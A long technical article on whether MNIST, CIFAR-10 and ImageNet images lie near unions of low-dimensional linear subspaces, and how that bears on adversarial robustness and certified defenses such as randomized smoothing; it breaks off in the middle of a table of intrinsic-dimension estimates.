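# Unions of linear subspaces in image data and their bearing on adversarial robustness

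## Adversarial examples and the union-of-subspaces model

A linear subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or the flat equivalent in more dimensions. A union of subspaces is the set of all points that lie on at least one of a finite number of subspaces. Researchers in statistics and computer vision have used such unions since the early 2000s to model data that fall into groups. More recently, the model has also been used to study adversarial robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if the images of each class lie close to a low-dimensional subspace of their own, robust classifiers can exist, some with a proof of how much alteration they tolerate. Whether real images meet this condition is an empirical question,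 and the answer depends a good deal on how the condition is defined.

### Images as vectors

A digital image is a grid of brightness values. Listing the values in one column gives a vector, so each image is a point in a space with one axis per value. The number of axes is called the ambient dimension.

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, has 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, scaled and centered. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 784. CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each pixel has three color values, so the ambient dimension is 3,072. ImageNet, in the version most papers use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers usually crop these photographs to 224 by 224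 pixels, which gives an ambient dimension of 150,528.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the small change to a test image that would most increase a network's error. They could alter the prediction almost at will with differences that no person could see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Networks with a different architecture or different training data often misclassified the same images, so the effect was not specific to one network. The definition has barely changed since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

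Researchers mostly measure a perturbation $\delta$ by its $\ell_2$ size, which is its Euclidean length, or its $\ell_\infty$ size, which is the largest change to any single value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 gray levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the customary limits for its public leaderboard: 0.5 in $\ell_2$ or 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10 allows a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of an image, which has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

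The simplest case for seeing why such small changes work is a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker can push every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ values and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score then moves by $\varepsilon m n$. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 that is about $96m$, the same effect as switching 96 values of average weight from black to white. For a fixed $\ell_\infty$ size, the change in score therefore grows with the dimension. The same method, with a deep network's gradient in place of the weights, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, with an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

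The robust risk of a classifier $f$ is the probability that an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can make it wrong. In Pal and colleagues' notation, for an image $x$ with true label $y$,

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,\text{some } \bar x \text{ with } \|\bar x-x\|_2\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(\bar x)\ne y\,\big].$$

The robust risk includes ordinary mistakes, because a perturbation of zero is allowed. A classifier can also have a low robust risk while ignoring its input. If 95% of the pictures are dogs and 5% are cats, a classifier that always outputs "dog" has a robust risk of 5% at any perturbation budget.

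Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. The robust accuracy reported in papers is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried. This is an upper bound on the true figure, and sometimes a poor one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 published models and found robust accuracy below the reported figure in all but one case, often by more than 10%.

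A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays constant on some set around the input, called the certified region. The share of test images that are classified correctly and certified for perturbations up to a given size is a lower bound on the accuracy under any attack of that size, including attacks not yet invented.

### Randomized smoothing

The certification method that matters most here is randomized smoothing. It turns any base classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, by majority vote: $g(x)$ is the class that $f$ returns most often on copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every value. If that class wins with probability $p>\tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

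$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, a vote of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64 and a vote of 99% a radius of 1.16.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by considering the worst possible $f$. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. Among all classifiers that assign the winning class to a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that assigns it to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For that classifier, the share drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, which is above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The proof doesn't depend on the internal structure of $f$, so it applies to networks of any size.

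In practice $p$ is unknown and has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its share, accepting a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Because the sample is finite, their formula certifies a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$ even if all 100,000 copies agree. The base classifier has to be accurate on noisy images, so they trained it on them. On ImageNet, where random guessing is 0.1% accurate, this gave 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0. Certifying each image took 110 seconds. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still ranked smoothing as the strongest certification method, with computing time as its main weakness.

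The radius is also the largest that can be certified from the vote shares alone. Certifying a larger region therefore requires more information, and Pal and colleagues observe that almost no certified defenses use the structure of the data.

### Subspaces in three dimensions

In three-dimensional space, the union of the plane $z=0$ and the $z$-axis contains $(3,4,0)$ and $(0,0,5)$ but not their sum, $(3,4,5)$. Each subspace is closed under addition and scaling, but the union is not closed under addition, which is why a union of small subspaces is a much tighter description than one subspace large enough to contain them all.

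Suppose the floor and the pole are two classes, and a classifier picks the nearer one. The point $(3,4,0)$ is 5 away from the pole, so a perturbation must be longer than $5/\sqrt2\approx3.5$ to change its label. At $(0.1,0,0)$, a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough. Linear subspaces always meet at the origin, so this kind of robustness depends on the data lying far from where the subspaces meet.

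The codimension of a set is the ambient dimension minus the set's own dimension. In three-dimensional space, a floor has codimension 1 and a pole has codimension 2. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) attribute much of adversarial vulnerability to high codimension. A classifier can be right everywhere on the set where the data lie and wrong just off it, and the higher the codimension, the more directions lead off the set. For example, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. If the image belonged to a 50-dimensional subspace, the noise's component along that subspace would have a length of only about 3.5.

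An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin, like a tabletop above the floor. Any affine subspace of dimension $d$ fits inside a linear one of dimension $d+1$, but replacing affine subspaces with these larger linear ones can make them indistinguishable. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Elhamifar and Vidal (2012) give the example of the lines $x=-1$ and $x=+1$ in a plane. The lines never touch, but the smallest linear subspace containing either one is the whole plane, so a linear model cannot tell them apart.

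Intrinsic dimension, a looser notion, is the number of independent directions in which data vary locally, whether the data are flat or curved. It can be far below the dimension of any subspace that contains the data. For example, the curve $(t,t^2,\dots,t^D)$ has intrinsic dimension one, but any $D$ of its points away from the origin span the full $D$-dimensional space, so no finite union of lower-dimensional subspaces contains it.

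### What "near" has to mean

Real images never lie exactly on a subspace, so the hypothesis is that they lie near one. Aldroubi, Anastasio and colleagues (2010), in *A Dimension Reduction Scheme for the Computation of Optimal Unions of Subspaces*, give a version that one can test. Points $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are $(l,k,\rho)$-sparse if there are $l$ subspaces $V_1,\dots,V_l$, each of dimension at most $k$, with

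$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_{1\le j\le l} d(f_i,V_j)^2\le\rho,$$

where $d$ is Euclidean distance.

Any finite set of images lies on a union of subspaces if the number or dimension of the subspaces is unlimited, so the claim is informative only with limits on both. For example, the lines from the origin through each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are one-dimensional subspaces that together contain the whole training set with zero residual. The same is true of 50,000 images of television static. A single subspace with the full ambient dimension also fits any dataset. Designers of clustering algorithms have to avoid both extremes. *Fusion Subspace Clustering for Incomplete Data* (2022) does this with one tuning weight. At zero, every point can have its own subspace, and at infinity all the subspaces fuse into one. *An Integer Programming Approach To Subspace Clustering With Missing Data* (2023)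 adds an explicit penalty on complexity, because larger subspaces leave smaller residuals.

Allowing only one subspace per class does not fully remove the problem. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and any 1,300 vectors in the 150,528-dimensional pixel space lie in a subspace of at most 1,300 dimensions. A perfect fit to a class's training images would therefore not be evidence for the model. The remedy is to fit the subspaces to some images and measure how far other images lie from them.

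For robustness, the residual also has to be small relative to the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square brightness of one half has a length of about 28. A subspace that captures 99% of its squared length leaves a residual of length 2.8, over five times the usual $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbation. That fit might be good enough for image compression, but it is too coarse at the scale of the attack. A limit on the total residual also allows a few images to lie far from the subspace while the rest fit well. Pal and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the images of a class lie within a small distance $\gamma$ of its subspace.

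### Four claims that often travel together

Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Emmanuel Candès, in *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011), say that many datasets sit close to several small subspaces at once, "reflecting the multiple categories or classes" of the observations. There are four claims in that sentence:

- images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels;
- they lie on several separate pieces;
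- the pieces are flat;
- each piece belongs to one class.

Evidence for one of these properties does not establish all of them. For example, two concentric spheres, one per class, are separate but not flat, and two classes can lie in the same plane.

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known test of whether image datasets fall into separate pieces, in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. A manifold is a surface that looks flat up close but may curve. Common image generators push a connected cloud of random noise through a continuous network, so their output cannot fall into disconnected pieces. They therefore trained either one generator on a whole dataset or one per class, with the same computing budget, and compared the results by FID, a score on which lower is better. Splitting by class improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7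 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10, while splitting at random made it worse on both.

Results on other datasets were less clear. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting by class worsened the score from 145.0 to 209.9. Brown and colleagues attribute this to too few images per class. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the random split did at least as well as the split by class. The test is also indirect, since two clusters of images connected by a thin region of rare images would probably produce the same pattern. Still, the estimated intrinsic dimension differed widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN, and such variation does not fit a single manifold of constant dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) counts both results in favor of a union.

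The dimension estimates from Brown and colleagues do not test whether the pieces are flat. Their estimator compares the distance to a point's $k$-th nearest neighbor with the distances to closer neighbors, so it would give a flat sheet and a gently rolled-up one nearly the same dimension. They also do not establish that each piece holds exactly one class. They use class labels as a rough stand-in for the pieces, reasoning that one can morph any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without passing through something that is not a 2.

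Pal and colleagues' robust classifiers depend on all four claims and also need the class subspaces to be far enough apart where the data lie. In principle, there is plenty of room for this. Elhamifar and Vidal call subspaces independent if their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span, and ten CIFAR-10 class subspaces could be independent with up to 307 dimensions each. But Pal and colleagues concede that real datasets might not have the structure they assume, and their conference slides name only MNIST as an example of data near linear subspaces.

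## Why some sets of images are nearly linear and others are not

Images lie close to a linear subspace when the differences between them come from adding and scaling images, as with changes in lighting. Photographs of one face under different lamps, for example, fit a nine-dimensional subspace well. Movement mostly doesn't act this way, and pictures of a single dot in different places fit no small subspace.

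### Light adds

If one lamp produces the image $x_1$ of a still scene and a second lamp produces $x_2$, both together produce $x_1+x_2$. Halving a lamp's power halves its image. Lamps cannot have negative power, so the images of a fixed object under all possible lighting form a convex cone, a set closed under addition and under multiplication by positive numbers. Computer-vision researchers call it the illumination cone.

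For a matte object, the value of a pixel under one distant lamp is

$$\max(\rho\, n\cdot s,\;0),$$

where $n$ is the direction the surface faces at that point, $\rho$ is the fraction of light it reflects, and $s$ points towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's power. Without the maximum, the image would depend linearly on the three coordinates of $s$, and all images would lie in a three-dimensional subspace. The maximum accounts for surfaces that face away from the lamp and stay black. It raises the exact dimension of the cone to the number of distinct directions in which the object's surface faces. Lee, Ho and Kriegman (2005), in *Acquiring Linear Subspaces for Face Recognition under Variable Lighting*, found that images of a face under 500 lamp directions spanned 497 dimensions.

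Ronen Basri and David Jacobs showed that nine dimensions are nevertheless almost enough. A matte surface collects light from the whole hemisphere above it, weighted by the cosine of the angle of arrival. Taken over all surface directions, this is a convolution of the incoming light with the kernel $\max(\cos\theta,0)$, which is so broad that fine detail in the lighting averages out. To make this exact, Basri and Jacobs expanded the lighting in spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines. There are $2l+1$ harmonics of order $l$, and higher orders carry finer detail. The convolution multiplies each order by a constant, and these constants fall off quickly:

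| Order $l$ | Harmonics | Share of the kernel's energy | Dimensions so far | Energy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37.5% | 1 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 50.0% | 4 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 11.7% | 9 | 99.2% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 0.6% | 25 | 99.8% |

Any image of the object is therefore close to a weighted sum of nine "harmonic images", one for each harmonic up to order 2. Eight of the nine cannot be photographed, because their harmonics require negative light from some directions, but software can render them from a 3D model. Images from a single viewpoint need even fewer dimensions, because the camera sees only the surfaces that face it, and the harmonics are not orthogonal over that half of the sphere. Ramamoorthi (2002), in *Analytic PCA construction for theoretical analysis of lighting variability in images*, calculated the principal components for this case and explained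 why about five are enough.

Lee, Ho and Kriegman tested the idea on 450 photographs from the Yale Face Database B, which showed ten people under 45 lights each. They gave each person a nine-dimensional subspace and assigned every photograph to the nearest one. With subspaces built from rendered harmonic images, the error rate in the most extreme lighting was 2.7%. They then looked for nine ordinary lamp positions that would work as well. Images rendered under those lamps gave 2.8%, and real photographs taken under the closest available lights gave no errors. The last result was somewhat easier to get because the basis photographs came from the same database as the test images. When they instead matched each test image to the nearest of the same nine training images, the error in extreme lighting rose to 7.0%, which is better evidence that the subspace matters. That method also did poorly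 in ordinary lighting, which few of the training images covered. On a larger set of 38 people, recognition was still reasonably good with five dimensions. Face recognition by sparse reconstruction, which writes a face as a combination of a few training faces, also relies on each person's images lying near a low-dimensional subspace.

This is about as linear as real images get, and the error is still large compared with an adversarial perturbation. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, losing 0.8% of the energy would leave a residual five times the usual $\ell_2$ limit on perturbations. The derivation also assumes a convex object, distant lamps and pixel values proportional to the light received. Ordinary image files instead store values roughly proportional to a power of the light. Brightening a whole scene still only rescales its image, but the image under two lamps is no longer the sum of the images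 under each lamp alone.

### Tracked points on a moving object

Movement can be linear too, if one records coordinates instead of brightness. Suppose software tracks points on a rigid object through $F$ frames of video, and the camera is affine, which is a good approximation when the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera. A point with 3D position $X$ then appears in frame $f$ at $A_fX+t_f$, where the 2-by-3 matrix $A_f$ and the shift $t_f$ are the same for every point on the object. Stacking the frames gives each point a trajectory of $2F$ numbers,

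$$w=\begin{pmatrix}A_1&t_1\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ A_F&t_F\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}X\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The large matrix has four columns, so all the trajectories lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions, however the object moves. With 30 frames, the full space has 60 dimensions. Tomasi and Kanade used this rank limit in 1992 to recover shape and motion from video.

A second object that moves independently has its own four-dimensional subspace, so sorting trajectories into subspaces also sorts the points by object. Sorting points this way became a standard test for subspace clustering. On Hopkins 155, a collection of video sequences with two or three motions, Elhamifar and Vidal's sparse subspace clustering put only about 2% of the points in the wrong group.

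The result depends on already knowing which point in one frame corresponds to which point in the next. Pixel values don't contain this matching, because each pixel records whatever is in front of it in that frame. The same rigid motion therefore looks very different when described by pixel values.

### One bright pixel

Moving a single white pixel through all $n$ positions in a black image gives $n$ images with one degree of freedom, the pixel's position. As vectors they are $e_1,\dots,e_n$, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two are orthogonal and $\sqrt2$ apart, however far the pixel moved. Together they span all $n$ dimensions.

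No low-dimensional subspace even comes close. If $P$ is the projection onto a $k$-dimensional subspace, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|Pe_i\|^2=\operatorname{trace}(P)=k,$$

so the subspace captures a share $k/n$ of the energy, whichever subspace it is. For a 32-by-32 grid and nine dimensions that is 0.9%, compared with 99% for lighting. Allowing several subspaces doesn't rescue the fit, because $l$ subspaces of dimension $k$ capture at most $lk/n$ between them. Ten subspaces of nine dimensions would get less than 9%.

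When the dot's positions do not overlap, all the images are equally far apart, so a nearest-neighbor estimate of intrinsic dimension would also be unreliable. If the dot is wider than its steps, neighboring images overlap and the estimate can recover the single degree of freedom. The span of the images still has a high dimension, however, and real images contain many small things that move.

### Edges and blur

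Objects in photographs are larger than a pixel, but most have sharp edges. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, studied what happens when such edges move. Consider a white square, ten pixels wide, on a black background in the CIFAR-10 format. Shifting it by one pixel changes 20 pixels in three color channels, a distance of $\sqrt{60}\approx7.7$. Shifting it by four pixels changes 80, a distance of 15.5. Four times the movement gives only twice the distance, because distance grows with the square root of the shift. (Even the one-pixel shift is 15 times the usual $\ell_2$ limit for attacks.)

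On a smooth curve, distance is proportional to movement for small steps, and the curve looks straight up close. The images of a moving, idealized sharp edge form a curve that never looks straight, however far one zooms in. When the edge shifts by $h$, the change in the image divided by $h$ has size $h^{-1/2}$, which grows without limit as $h$ shrinks, so the derivative does not exist. Wakin and colleagues conclude that a family of images with moving sharp edges is nowhere differentiable and has no tangent planes, and that relabeling the positions cannot fix this.

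Blurring restores it. A blurred edge changes gradually as it moves, and the resulting family is smooth. Its tangent plane depends on the amount of blur, though. For a disk that can move in two directions, Wakin and colleagues proved that reducing the blur to a fraction $\alpha$ of its former width turns the tangent plane through an angle whose cosine approaches

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\alpha^2+1}}$$

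when the blur is small. Halving the blur turns the plane by 26.6°, and cutting it to a tenth turns it by 64°. Every finer level of detail brings in new directions. In a digital image this has to stop at the size of a pixel, but the authors found that it continues until then. They also found that moving the disk by a fixed fraction of the blur width turns the plane by about the same angle at every scale, so the nearly flat region is about as wide as the blur.

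In one experiment, this was enough to locate a disk in a 256-by-256 image. One linear step on a heavily blurred version gave a first guess that was off by 15% of the image's width in one direction and 19% in the other. Three more steps on progressively sharper versions reduced the error to far less than a pixel.

A bump of light moving around a ring of 1,024 positions shows how the bump's width affects linear dimension. The principal components of the images are sinusoids, and each one's energy is the bump's power at that frequency. A Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of one pixel needs about 600 dimensions to capture 99% of the energy, while one with a standard deviation of 32 pixels needs 19.

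Handwritten digits vary little enough for local flatness to help. In 1993, Simard, LeCun and Denker smoothed digit images and gave each one a seven-dimensional tangent plane, with directions for shifting, rotating, scaling and stretching the digit and for thickening its strokes. Comparing planes instead of single images cut the error of a nearest-neighbor classifier on postal digits from about 5.5% to 2.6%. Each example had its own affine plane, which is a much weaker assumption than one linear subspace per digit. Later papers on subspace clustering commonly give 12 as the dimension of a digit's subspace, citing Hastie and Simard (1998). MNIST's preparation also helps, because centering and scaling each digit removes most of the variation in position and size.

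### Small patches

Cutting an image into small square patches also limits how far things can move. Three related kinds of model treat these patches as lying near a union of subspaces.

Mixtures of Gaussians assign each patch to one of several bell-shaped clouds. If a cloud has large variance in only a few directions, its patches lie near a low-dimensional subspace. To denoise a patch, the method picks the most likely cloud and multiplies the patch's component along each of the cloud's axes by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the variance on that axis and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This nearly erases the components along low-variance axes and barely changes those along high-variance axes. In 2011, Zoran and Weiss used 200 Gaussians for 8-by-8 patches. On photographs with noise of 25 gray levels, their method reduced the typical error to about 9, slightly better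 than BM3D, the standard method at the time.

Sparse coding builds each patch from a few elements of a learned dictionary. Each choice of elements spans its own subspace, so the dictionary of 256 elements that Elad and Aharon (2006) used to denoise images gives about 175 million subspaces from choices of four elements alone. Hybrid linear models fit a smaller set of affine subspaces directly. Hong, Wright and colleagues (2006) fitted them to image blocks at several scales and got more compact representations than wavelets did for a wide range of images and error levels.

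For *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images* (2003), Lee, Pedersen and Mumford took 5,000 random 3-by-3 patches from each of 4,167 photographs and kept the 20% with the most contrast, 4.2 million in all. They subtracted each patch's average brightness and divided by its contrast, which places every patch on a seven-dimensional sphere. Most of the patches were concentrated in clusters and along curved, low-dimensional surfaces. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford objected to methods that assume a linear change of basis, because objects in a scene hide one another, which is not a linear operation. Pedersen and Lee found similar curved structures for edges, bars and blobs when they described images by filters at several scales instead of raw 3-by-3 patches.

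In *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007) identified the main surface as a Klein bottle, the shape made by gluing together the opposite sides of a rectangle, one pair directly and the other after a flip. The surface consists of patches whose brightness varies in only one direction, as a quadratic function of position. Rotating that direction moves a patch around the surface, as does turning an edge into a bar and then into the opposite edge.

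Carlsson (2009), in *Topology and Data*, describes how researchers found the Klein bottle. With a coarse estimate of density, the densest patches formed a single loop, made up of gradients in every direction. A finer estimate showed two more loops, which ran from edges to bars in the vertical and horizontal directions. The full Klein bottle appeared only after the researchers picked 30 points on the predicted surface where they expected data to be rarest, mostly slanted bars, and added the real patches nearest to those points. Simply including more patches had not revealed it. Carlsson also notes that the patches are scattered over the whole sphere, so no point on it is very far from the data. The Klein bottle therefore describes where patches are common, and it would not support an assumption like Pal and colleagues' that every image lies within a small distance of the model.

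The curved surface and the successful linear models are compatible. All the patches on the ideal Klein bottle lie in the five-dimensional linear space of quadratic functions with zero average, within the eight dimensions left after subtracting the average. The surface has only two dimensions, or three if contrast can vary. A single subspace therefore fits it loosely, and many small flat pieces can follow it more closely.

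But the pieces correspond to features such as edge orientation, and images of cats and trucks both contain vertical edges. Patch models also don't give a small union for whole images. A 32-by-32 image has 16 separate 8-by-8 patches, and if each can use any of 200 subspaces, the whole image has about $6.6\times10^{36}$ possible combinations.

### Pose, occlusion and clutter

Turning an object moves its edges and changes which surfaces are visible. To handle this, *From Few to Many*, by Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman, gives each person a separate lighting subspace for each sampled pose. In tests on 4,050 photographs of ten people in nine poses under 45 lights, the method made almost no errors except under the most extreme lighting. This union of subspaces works on real images, but it requires many subspaces per person and a 3D model of each face to compute them.

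Occlusion also causes abrupt changes that blurring does not remove. When a square slides across an image, two of its edges move. Once it starts to leave the frame, only one does. Wakin and colleagues calculate that the direction in which the image is changing turns by 45° at that moment. The direction also changes abruptly when a new face of a solid object comes into view. A cube can rotate in three ways, and from a typical angle its images vary in three directions. When the cube is seen exactly face-on, they vary in five, because tipping it forward reveals a different side from tipping it back.

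Background clutter raises the dimension of the class subspaces and makes them overlap. The background of a photograph usually has little to do with the class of the object in front of it. If the subspace for dogs has to fit dogs on grass, on sofas and in snow, it needs directions for grass, sofas and snow, and so does the subspace for cats. The overlap is worse for robustness than the higher dimension, because Pal and colleagues' classifiers require the class subspaces to be well separated where the data lie.

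### What to expect from uncropped photographs

A typical ImageNet photograph has an object at an unknown position, size and pose, often partly hidden, with sharp edges and an arbitrary background. A modest number of principal components should still account for most of the energy, since broad areas of light and color behave like heavily blurred images. The remaining energy should be spread thinly over very many dimensions, with no clear cutoff for how many components to keep. Much of this remaining energy comes from edges, and it is not small compared with an adversarial perturbation.

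The leading subspaces of different classes should also be similar. In the ring example, the principal components are sinusoids whatever the bump's shape. Two classes of differently shaped bumps that can appear anywhere on the ring could therefore share the same leading subspace, and a classifier that picks the nearest subspace could not separate them. Photographers tend to center their subjects and keep them upright, so the subspaces of real classes should still differ somewhat, but probably much less than those of two faces in a fixed pose.

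Shrinking an image removes detail and also makes shifts smaller in pixels. A seven-pixel shift in a 224-pixel photograph becomes a one-pixel shift at CIFAR-10's resolution. If these arguments are right, a few subspaces should fit whole CIFAR-10 images better than full-size ImageNet images, and should fit MNIST best, because its digits are centered and its backgrounds are blank.

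## How closely CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pixels fit a few subspaces

The published measurements mostly agree with the expected order, in which MNIST fits best and ImageNet worst. Many papers estimate how many directions image data vary in, but very few measure how far new images lie from a flat subspace fitted to their class. The robustness results depend on that distance.

### What principal components leave over

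The most direct test fits principal components to the training images of one class, keeps the first $k$, and measures how much of the squared length of new images from that class lies outside their span. The leftover length corresponds to the distance $\gamma$ in Pal and colleagues' assumption. The test can't show that different classes have different subspaces, because a few smooth patterns of light and color would fit images of cats and trucks about equally well.

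For a CIFAR-10 image of length 28, a subspace must capture 99.97% of the squared length to leave a residual no longer than 0.5, the usual $\ell_2$ limit on adversarial perturbations.

*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) plots the variance of CIFAR-10 along each principal component. The variances fall off roughly exponentially, with a few large values and a long tail. People can't see what the tail components contribute to a picture, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) finds that low-variance directions still help tell the classes apart.

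For ImageNet, *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports a principal component analysis of the 50,000 validation photographs, cropped to the labeled object and shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The first component is overall brightness and explains about 24% of the variance, and the first five together explain about 40%. By contrast, nine dimensions hold 99% of the energy in images of a matte object under changing light. The percentages are not exactly comparable, because energy includes the average image and variance does not, but the gap is large. Cropping also removes much of the variation in position and size, so a few components would probably explain even less of the variance in whole photographs.

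These components are computed from all classes together. Held-out residuals for each class are hard to find for CIFAR-10, although computing them takes only minutes on a laptop. They are even harder to find for full-size ImageNet images.

### Picking the nearest subspace

A nearest-subspace classifier fits one subspace to each class and assigns an image to the class whose subspace is closest, as in Lee, Ho and Kriegman's face test. High accuracy shows that the subspaces distinguish the classes, but not that images lie near them, because the correct subspace only has to be closer than the others. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the subspaces may just have the wrong dimension.

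MNIST illustrates the second problem. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation via Nearest Constrained Subspace Classifier* (2020), a nearest-subspace classifier trained on 600 digits per class got only 54.7% of 1,000 test digits right. But its class subspaces had nearly 600 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so each captured most of any digit image, whatever its class. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 12-dimensional digit subspaces that clustering papers usually assume. A classifier that used small local subspaces, with an estimated dimension of eight, got 96.0% of the same digits right. So handwritten digits are flat enough over short distances for a linear model to work well, as Simard, LeCun and Denker's work on tangent planes had already suggested.

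Nearest-subspace classifiers do worse on CIFAR-10. *Radon cumulative distribution transform subspace modeling for image classification* (2020) describes one that first applies a transform designed to make shifts and changes of scale behave linearly. On MNIST digits that had been moved and distorted, it beat the same classifier applied to raw pixels. On a grayscale version of CIFAR-10, every convolutional network tested beat it, and the paper presents CIFAR-10 as a case where the method fails. The transform handles a single object moving on a blank background, which is not what real photographs show. A nearest-subspace accuracy for ImageNet pixels is hard to find.

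### Subspace clustering on raw pixels

Subspace clustering tries to find groups and their subspaces without labels. If it recovered the classes from raw pixels, that would be strong evidence that the images lie on several subspaces, with one class on each. Failure would be weaker evidence against this, because an algorithm can miss subspaces that lie close together.

Photographs of faces under changing light pass this test. Elhamifar and Vidal's subspace clustering method, applied to unprocessed face photographs, put 1.86% of the images in the wrong group when the set contained two people and 10.94% when it contained ten. *Scalable Deep k-Subspace Clustering* (2018) reports that no subspace clustering method had given satisfactory results on raw MNIST images.

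*Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs* (2018) compared several established methods on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three scored between 10.1% and 10.4%, about what one gets by putting every image in the same group, and the paper's own method reached 24% to 26%. The paper attributes the low scores to CIFAR-10 violating the assumption of linear subspaces. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the classes are curved or overlapping. *Unsupervised Manifold Linearizing and Clustering* (2023) reports low accuracy even on features learned by a self-supervised network, one trained without labels, until further training made those features more linear.

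### Counting directions with nearest neighbors

Most of the evidence people cite for images being low-dimensional concerns intrinsic dimension. The standard reference is *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which used an estimator that Levina and Bickel developed in the 2000s.

Suppose that near an image $x$ the data fill a $d$-dimensional set evenly. The number of images within a distance $r$ of $x$ then grows like $r^d$. When $d$ is large, nearly all of these images sit close to the outer edge of the ball, so the nearest neighbor is hardly nearer than the tenth. The estimator turns this crowding into a number. With $T_j(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbor,

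$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\text{average of }\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)},$$

taken over every image $x$ and every $j$ below $k$.

An average log ratio of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10, and one of 0.025 gives 40.

Using 3 to 20 neighbors, Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension at 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 values. When they shrank ImageNet images to CIFAR-10's size and used pairs of classes with 3 to 5 neighbors, the estimates were 15 to 22 for ImageNet and 11 to 18 for CIFAR-10. Some of the extra dimension in large photographs therefore seems to come from detail that shrinking removes, although using only two classes at a time also left fewer images to choose neighbors from, which may also have affected the estimates.

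To check the method, they used images whose maximum dimension they knew. They generated these with BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed most of the numbers at zero. Because the generator is built from linear and piecewise linear steps, the dimension of its images can't exceed the number of inputs left free. With 10 free inputs and pictures of basenji dogs, the estimates settled near 10.

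The check went less well at higher dimensions. With 10,000 basenji images, the estimates for different numbers of free inputs were:

| Free inputs | Estimate with 3 neighbors | Estimate with 20 neighbors |
|---|---|---|
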